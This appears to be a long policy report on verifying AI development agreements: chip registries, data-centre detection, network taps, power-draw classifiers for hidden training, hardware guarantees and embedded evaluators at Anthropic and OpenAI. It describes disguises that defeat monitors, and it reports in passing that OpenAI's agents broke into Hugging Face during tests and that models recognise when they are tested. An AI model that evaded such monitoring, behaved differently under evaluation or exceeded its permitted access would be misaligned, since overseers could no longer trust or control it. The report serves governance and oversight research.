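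AI has no equivalent of the 8 kg, because nobody knows how much secret research would give a country a decisive lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development while one is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to detect this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Catching up would take 12 months if the follower resumed at the start of the pause, but 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, because both countries keep adding chips. Inspectors who need ten months to find a violation would therefore be in time at first but too late a year into the pause.

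With monthly inspections that each have a 10% chance of detecting a violation (q = 0.1), about 12 inspections fit into the window at the start, 8 after one year and 5 after two. By the inspection formula, the chance of detection in time falls from 72% to 57% and then 41%, even though the inspectors are as good as before.

Deterrence can work with less. In Gan's example, cheating successfully is worth 3.2 to a country, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, and getting caught, which restarts the race, is worth 1. A 32% chance of timely detection makes cheating no better than complying, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. However, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The payoffs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If successful cheating were worth 6, deterrence would require a 70% chance of detection. A government that expects superintelligence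 to decide the future balance of power might well value successful cheating that highly.

### What made arms control checkable

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Missiles are large, so inspectors could count them and measure them with simple tools. The ban was total, so a single missile of the wrong type was a violation. Keeping banned missiles in working order would also have required test flights, which the other side could monitor from a distance. Each country posted monitors outside one of the other's missile plants to check anything leaving that was large enough to be a banned missile. Inspectors visited only declared sites, so each country relied on satellites and spies to find any others.

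Nuclear material takes more effort to track, but it is rare, gives off radiation and is the hardest part of a weapon to obtain. States keep accounts of it, and inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing containers and taking samples. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with older weapons and notes that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification regime. A laboratory can grow a dangerous organism from a tiny sample, using the same equipment that makes vaccines, so inspectors would learn little from counting or weighing what they found. The Soviet Union joined the convention and still ran a large secret weapons programme. Chemical weapons do have an inspection regime, under which any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any member state. Scher notes that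 no member has ever used this right.

Frontier AI has something in common with each case. A very large data centre is as hard to hide as a missile plant. Inspectors could account for chips much as they do for uranium, although *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Research ideas and copied model weights are closer to biology because they take up almost no space and have many legitimate uses.

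In a 2023 study, Baker was optimistic about verifying training runs that use thousands of specialised chips, the part of AI development that resembles nuclear material. Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems would shrink to ones that nuclear verifiers had already managed, provided that governments developed affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and set up an early, incomplete inspection system that they could strengthen later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

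Baker also reports that the strongest system of each type has had no known major failure. But few states are known to have tried to cheat these systems, so the record may be due as much to a lack of attempts as to good inspectors.

Later researchers accept much of the analogy but doubt that there is enough time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear regime still has significant gaps after decades of work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Their judgement rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,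 suggest a way to start sooner, since physical inspections can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet, although inspectors would see more than they would with those tools.

### Checking a fact without seeing the secret

Countries have refused inspections for fear of spying, as the Soviet Union did in its first arms-limitation talks with the United States. Later treaties dealt with this by restricting what inspectors could see. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host country opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads. Inspectors could count them without learning how they worked.

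Baker and colleagues describe a digital version of the cover for AI models. The company supplies its encrypted weights, and the verifier supplies encrypted test questions. A program that both sides have examined runs the test on hardware meant to prevent either from tampering, and returns only a pass or a fail. Neither side sees what the other supplied, so the company cannot prepare the model for the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a form of this with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the existing hardware protections.

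If the hardware is not compromised, this protects weights very well. A thousand pass-or-fail answers contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Methods are harder to protect because, as Scher notes, algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. A rival might need only one answer showing that a company had used a particular technique. The two sides would therefore have to agree on both the machine and the questions the verifier may ask it.

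### Three commitments compared

The table rates three sample commitments by these standards. The ratings are judgements, and they assume that the company lets inspectors in and that the inspectors have only the tools available in late 2026.

| Commitment | Is a breach clearly defined? | Can inspectors check declared activity? | Can they find undeclared activity? | Can they find it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
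| No training run above 10²⁶ operations | Good, if later training counts | Fair | Fair | Good |
| No use of a new model for research for 60 days | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Adequate alignment testing before release | Poor | Good for whether tests took place | Good for public models | Good, if inspectors see the results before release |

The cap on training runs is the easiest commitment to check. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months, assuming they work at 40% of their peak speed. It would need a large building and tens of megawatts of power, or many smaller sites working together, and it would last long enough to give inspectors several chances to find it. Anthropic is right, though, that a training run is easier to conceal than a missile silo. The cap is easy to check partly because it doesn't cover smaller runs. The small experiments in Scher's example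 took around 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the limit, and AI researchers could run a great many of them without breaking the commitment.

The 60-day rule comes closer to limiting what worries people about recursive self-improvement, but it is much harder to check. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a company could put a copy on a small cluster that inspectors don't know about. On the chips that inspectors do know about, a model writing code for a customer looks much like one writing code for its successor. Companies already scan their models' work for forbidden uses, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. Proving to an outsider that the scan covered everything would be much harder.

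Time is also short. Two monthly inspections with q = 0.1 would have only a 19% chance of catching a violation within the 60 days. A 90% chance would require an inspection about every three days, so in practice the verifier would need continuous records. A late discovery could still justify a penalty, but the company would keep whatever it had learned from the model.

The promise of adequate alignment testing has the opposite problem, because nobody can confirm that the testing was adequate. Undeclared activity matters less here, since everyone can see a public release and an inspector can confirm that the released model is the one the company tested. Models that stay inside the company would escape the rule, however. Nuclear inspectors compare physical measurements with objective standards, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that AI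 has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

A regulator could make a company's promise of "adequate" testing verifiable by replacing "adequate" with a list of tests, a minimum amount of computing for each and a maximum failure rate. An inspector could then check whether the company had met these requirements. But the company could truthfully report full compliance even if the model was unsafe to release.

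## Checking chips, data centres and training runs

A limit on compute is easier to check than a promise about research because compute depends on physical objects. Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, and the chips use so much electricity that large clusters are hard to hide. Very few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced lithography machines. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An agreement could therefore start by monitoring a few factories.

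### What a large training run needs

The US government has already used 10²⁶ operations as a dividing line. From October 2023 until January 2025, an executive order required developers to report any training run above that size, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recall. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak, such a run needs:

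10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 100,000 H100s could finish the training run in 29 days. An H100 draws a little over a kilowatt, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so the site would need more than 100 megawatts.

The same training run needs a smaller site if it uses newer chips. If a 2026 chip does five times as much useful work as an H100 and draws 2.5 kilowatts, the run takes about 580,000 chip-days, or 19,000 chips for a month, at just under 50 megawatts. The figures for the chip are round numbers for illustration, since real ones depend on the model of chip and on how precisely it calculates.

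| Size of run | H100s for one month | Power | 2026 chips for one month | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 96,000 | Over 100 MW | 19,000 | 48 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 9,600 | Over 10 MW | 1,900 | 4.8 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 960 | Over 1 MW | 190 | 0.5 MW |

A developer who took six months could complete the 10²⁶ run with even less, using about 3,200 of the newer chips and 8 megawatts of power.

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, has the lowest limit. Its draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers have already completed runs above that limit, including the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, which took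 about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the limit seems strict enough to prevent a large secret run. But they could reach 10²² in 18 days, so a small unmonitored cluster could still be used for many experiments.

### Counting and locating chips

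A chip registry would follow each new AI chip from the factory to an approved data centre and record any later transfer. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. If those million chips were all as powerful as an H100 and were in one place, they could finish the 10²⁶ run in three days. They are probably scattered among many owners, but a registry would still give much better assurance about future chips than about existing ones.

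Registries also depend on chips staying where their owners say they are. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. The chip signs its reply with a key stored inside it, which makes it hard for another machine to answer in its place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds must be less than 400 km away. This is precise enough to confirm that a chip is in the right country, but not to identify the building. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated these checks on H100s.

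The United States may soon require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. In May 2025, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act to stop AI chips from being smuggled into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require such a mechanism. The department could choose location pings, but it could also settle for company attestations or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner might have time to prepare. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is a good one, because an inspection is much less useful when the owner expects it.

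In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him that of course the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

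On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report, the bill includes the Chip Security Act and Congress is expected to pass it within days.

Even if Congress passes it, the act will do little for an agreement on pacing. It applies to chips in foreign countries, while American companies do much of their training at home. It also covers only a chip's location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, stresses that the text does not require a kill switch or anything else that would limit what a chip can do. However, if the Commerce Department chose location pings, manufacturers would have to deploy location checks widely, and a later agreement could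 adopt the same technology.

### Finding data centres from outside

Satellites can pick out a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers would be unusual on one that small, since in the United States they are rare on commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

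Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one. The sample had only four small sites, so this is weak evidence about exactly where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100s depends on this one open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records can also help identify data centres, because they use roughly the same amount of power day and night. However, so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. One estimate is that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit all the sites above 10 megawatts, but not all those above 0.1 megawatts.

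In the training example, satellite images would very probably reveal 100,000 H100s, but the six-month run on newer chips would use less than 10 megawatts, as would a one-month run of 10²⁴ operations on either chip. This assumes the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

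### Watching data-centre networks

At a known data centre, inspectors could limit or record the data moving through its cables. Chips that train one large model together have to exchange updates constantly, while separate copies of a finished model can work almost independently. A cap on the bandwidth between small groups of chips would therefore slow large training runs and leave most inference unaffected. Scher and Thiergart explored this idea in their survey of verification mechanisms. It works only as long as training needs fast connections, and researchers are developing methods that need less communication. Partly for this reason, Scher suggests that an agreement might also prohibit research that would undermine its verification, such as work on decentralised training.

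A network tap records traffic without restricting it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed one for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. It works in four steps:

1. The tap computes a hash of all the data that enters or leaves.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the company stores the data.
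3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the company sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks that the company's declared work would have produced that data.

If a company misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record. Optical splitters let the company see exactly what the verifier receives, so the design needs no processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not built one. The design assumes that someone guards the building so that no data can leave by another route.

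The tap is meant to stop a company from secretly moving the results of undeclared work out of the data centre. It does not directly reveal work whose results stay inside. This is a serious limitation for overseeing recursive self-improvement, because a model could help design its successor and train it in the same building. Cankaya and colleagues suggest also tapping the network between the chips, which would capture parts of the computation itself.

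### Telling training from inference

A chip's power use depends on the work it does. Unlike inference, training involves calculating how the weights should change and then updating them, and the update produces a recognisable pattern of power use.

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to distinguish training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. It used one reading of each kind per second, had no access to the model or its data, and was 98.2% accurate on nine types of chip. They then disguised training in 20 ways and tested the classifier on each disguise without having trained it on that one. Accuracy averaged 92% but fell to 43% on the hardest disguise. The method also assumes that the chip's owner cannot falsify the readings, and preventing that would require security features that current chips lack.

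An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, a more recent Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they could tell training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy. They detected three of four kinds of disguised training at least 99% of the time. They detected the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after adding a test for the weight update. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, whether or not they were detected.

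These classifiers learn from examples of prohibited work, so a new disguise may defeat them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of recordings that contained training and detected all 188 periods of training hidden within inference, after a median of three seconds. However, if the company corrupts the recording of permitted work that the method learns from, the method can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

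Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips. This may work well, since a large training run uses thousands at once. Neither probe study tested this, because each used a single H200. Kimpson's model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million weights.

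Power readings are worse at showing how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much work could be hidden, but that the limit is much tighter if the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

### Re-running part of the work

Repeating an entire frontier training run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would repeat only samples of it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a system for this in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep enough records to prove which training run produced each snapshot. Governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

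To test a sample, an inspector starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the training on the declared data with the declared code, and compares the result with the next saved set. If a developer divides a 10²⁶-operation run into 1,000 segments, repeating one takes 10²³ operations, or about 2,900 H100-days. Dividing the run into 100,000 segments cuts that to 29 H100-days, which a small trusted cluster could manage. But the developer then has to store 100 times as many sets of weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, storage rises from 2 petabytes to 200.

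When an inspector repeats a developer's computation, the results will rarely match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspector has to allow some difference, which a dishonest developer might exploit. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to fool such checks. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed methods in 2023 for confirming which data a developer used to train a model, but Scher judges that these also need more research before inspectors could rely on them.

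Inspectors could check inference in much the same way, by giving the declared model a sample of recorded requests and comparing its answers with the recorded ones. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the company also has to record the random numbers used. Tiny numerical differences can still change a word. Cryptographic proofs could in theory replace rerunning the requests, but Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a company could pass one such scheme with little computation and without running the real model.

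These methods check only the work a company declares. A second training run would not appear in the records of the first, so inspectors also need the chip counts, taps or power readings to confirm that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

### Hardware that enforces the rules

All these tools detect violations after they begin. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a proposed way to prevent them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea, on which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned three reports.

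A FlexHEG would seal each powerful chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says this processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer and prove to outsiders, without revealing the company's secrets, that the chip had stayed within agreed limits. It could cap the number of operations or prevent the chip from running without a licence. The report calls the devices "conceptual". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the devices into new chips and adding them to existing ones.

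Automatic enforcement would largely solve the problem of finding violations too late, but it would also make the device a target. Each country would want proof that the other had not put a hidden flaw in the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique for checking for such flaws gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Owners could not repair these flaws after installation. A device that can stop a chip also gives great power to whoever controls it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

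### How ready the tools are

Baker and colleagues' 2025 survey, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, sorts verification methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could in principle verify compliance without the others. Baker and colleagues concluded that the human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

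*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It finds that treaty proposals rely on ways to meter computing on chips, prove how a developer trained a model, enforce limits in hardware and protect secrets during inspections. It finds none of these reliable enough yet for a treaty. Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years of serious work therefore still looks reasonable for the full set, although the power-reading experiments of 2026 have moved one part from theory to laboratory tests.

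Most plans rely on simpler methods in the meantime. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a chip registry, but only three include re-running declared work. Scher and Thiergart's survey covers most of the measures in the comparison.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips already in monitored sites. They believe today's methods would be technically sufficient there because inspectors could cut the power if they remained unsure. Cutting the power would stop a violation, but it would also stop every customer's work at the site, so governments would hesitate to do it over an ambiguous reading. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not assess legal, commercial and sovereignty objections.

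The overall burden of a full system is unclear. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari use do not slow the chips down, whereas a more detailed method they cite adds at least 1,200% to the running time. Outside probes are simple devices, but a verifier would need physical access to the chips and probably staff on site at all times.

The table rates the tools by their state in early December 2026 and by whether they could show what a company is using a model for. The ratings in the last column are judgements.

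| Tool | State of development | Could it show the purpose of the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Partial private data; no global registry | No |
| Location check | Demonstrated on H100s | No |
| Satellite search | Usable for sites above about 10 MW | No |
| Network tap | Design only | Only if someone examines the stored data |
| Workload classifier | Tested on machines with up to eight chips | No; it separates training from inference |
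| Re-running samples | Research | Partly, if someone examines the code and requests |
| FlexHEG | Concept | Possibly, with software nobody has written |

### Smaller runs and smaller sites

Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute cap and shrink the site that inspectors have to find. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, in two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ run by using about 2,100 of the 2026 chips for a month. The site would draw 5 megawatts, and satellites would probably miss it. Better chips would shrink the site further, and training methods that need less communication could let developers spread the work over several sites.

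Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find and monitor many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones should remain effective for longer, since a lower limit does not make chips in a monitored building harder to watch. This is a good reason to set up a registry before a dangerous project needs only a few hundred chips.

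### Knowing what the computing is for

A limit on recursive self-improvement would be hard to verify for a more basic reason than the size of sites. A model writing a customer's software and a model writing code for its successor both run inference in the same way and draw about the same power. Classifiers that recognise training well cannot tell these two uses apart, and better sensors would not help much, because the difference is in the meaning of the text.

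AI research also involves experiments, many of them small training runs that a classifier might recognise. That helps if an agreement bans training on the site altogether. But under a waiting period or a cap on research compute, the company may still train models for permitted reasons, such as adapting one to a customer's needs. Reinforcement learning is also harder to tell apart from inference, because the model spends much of the process running inference to generate attempts. Scher expects most realistic definitions of prohibited research to be hard to enforce by classifying what chips do.

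People or software would therefore have to examine what the model reads and writes, as the automated scans for AI research that Scher suggests would do. With network taps and a secure facility, these scans might show inspectors only suspected violations. They would need to cover messages between agents inside the data centre as well as traffic with customers. To give much confidence, they would also have to cover almost every cluster able to run the model.

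Even a perfect reading of a request to a model would not always show whether it broke a rule on recursive self-improvement. A start-up might ask the model to repair its training code as ordinary business, while the same request from the developer's own agents could break the rule. An inspector would also have to know who sent the request and where the result went.

Reviewing large training runs could get around part of this problem. Scher suggests that inspectors check the code of every run on a monitored cluster for new methods. A company could do forbidden research on a few hidden chips, but to benefit fully it would eventually have to use the results in a large run, where a reviewer might recognise them. Inspectors would therefore detect the research only once a company used it, possibly months later. Code review also works better for enforcing a ban on new methods than a limit on who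 may discover them, because the code does not show whether a person or a model had the idea.

A government could also write a rule that depends less on what the computing is for. It could require companies to serve customers from some data centres and do research in others, and cap the number of chips at the research sites. Inspectors can already count those chips. They would also have to confirm that the other sites served outside customers, which is harder but mostly requires checking accounts and traffic. The cap would slow both AI-led and human-led research. Companies would probably resist it more than they would resist a sensor on a power cable, because they could no longer move chips between the two uses when demand changes.

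## Checking from inside the companies

An employee who can open the project can usually tell whether a model is writing software for a customer or training code for its successor, which a power meter cannot show. An outside assessor with the same access could read what people asked the model to do, find out which team asked, and trace how the result was used in the next experiment.

### What an assessor could check

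Suppose again that a company has promised not to use a new model for AI research for 60 days. An assessor with an employee's access could check this in four steps:

1. Find out when training ended, using the training logs and the dates on the saved weights.
2. List every person, team and automated agent with permission to run the model.
3. Read a sample of the model's work from those 60 days, and search the company's research code for changes the model wrote.
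4. Ask researchers which model they have been using, and compare their answers with the logs.

The logs would miss a copy that someone ran outside the company's normal systems, which is why the interviews matter. The company also writes the logs itself, so the assessor needs some assurance they are complete. Chip counts and network taps can help show whether the logged work accounts for all the computing.

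An assessor can also look at how a company tests its models. For example, staff may have tested an earlier version than the one they later used, or repeated a failed test until the model passed. OpenAI had monitoring software but did not run it on the tests in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. An assessor could have found this out beforehand by asking which safeguards were switched on, whereas a sensor on a power cable would not have revealed it.

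### Embedded evaluators and bank supervisors

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. They would examine a company's training process as well as its finished models, so they might find a flaw before one model passed it on to the next.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, about a month after Amodei's pledge, that it had started giving a METR team this access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand frontier models and hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

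*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article in the Ukrainian press, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. The company can require redactions only in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, without revealing the redacted material.

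METR is funded by donations, and it took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of the company's research speed. It does accept free use of companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's models mostly for data analysis.

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors are government employees who have a legal right to see a bank's records and can order it to change what it does, but they usually keep their findings confidential. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings but cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

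Even legal authority may not be enough to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems, but neither they nor the bank acted quickly enough. An AI company could likewise give evaluators excellent access and then leave their warnings unanswered.

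OpenAI has moved more cautiously than Anthropic. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also embed evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments to the White House and did not mention the promise, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company may be backing away from it. The agreements cover only a first phase, so OpenAI could still widen access later.

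### More access and more redaction

METR assessed Anthropic several times in the autumn of 2026, under very different terms. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, along with a few tests of its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal document. The assessment of Anthropic's research speed was much more thorough.

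| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of Mythos 5.1, published 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Review on misalignment, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto it or redact any part |
| Assessment of research speed, published 5 November | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
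| Embedded evaluation, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto; redactions only in set categories |

Anthropic could have blocked the whole October review but redacted nothing. In the November assessment, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, probably because METR had seen far more. The October review was short and covered one document, so it contained few trade secrets. For the November assessment, METR's team saw detailed data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as forecasts for a future model. A company may be willing to show outsiders its most sensitive data only if it can control what they publish.

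Anthropic's stated reason, that the evidence could speed up other developers, makes sense, but it will apply to every assessment of this kind, because the best evidence about why research has become faster will often be a description of the methods that made it faster.

METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity gives readers good reason to want a second opinion, which only someone with access to the evidence can give.

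One answer would be to show the full evidence in confidence to a second evaluator or the government. Mowshowitz wants Congress to read METR's unredacted report and supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. The narrower redaction rights that Anthropic announced in October may also help. METR began its study of research speed in August, before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic kept the right to redact anything in that study that was not public. The first similar study under the new terms will show whether "model architecture" is a narrow category or covers most of what METR wants to publish.

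The public has already learned something from METR's access that it could not have learned otherwise. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version of the same report its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2, as Brinsa notes. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement left out how close the company believed it was to its own threshold, though it was not false.

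### METR's verdicts on the risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed three sections of these reports in 2026. Each time, it agreed that the risk was low but found something wrong or uncertain in Anthropic's account.

The first review, in May, dealt with automated research in the February report. Besides doubting the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. METR also wrote an updated review to match the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The process could therefore expose a mistake and prompt changes,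 but only months after the original report.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's section on misalignment and called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that July's models posed a low risk, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

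That reasoning gives little assurance about later models. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough harm, each improvement in its capabilities weakens the case that it is safe. The May verdict had the same problem because it relied partly on what Opus 4.6 could not yet do.

In its November review of the section on automated research, METR again judged the risk low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading the public version, Cotra went further and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

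Neither finding obliged Anthropic to act, because Anthropic decides when its own policy applies. METR can publish a disagreement, and a company that presents itself as careful has a real incentive to avoid that embarrassment. An embedded evaluator would be a much stronger check if its finding automatically triggered the safeguards attached to a threshold and the company had to give public reasons for lifting them.

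### Voluntary promises and legal duties

The American government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it originally had no deadlines.

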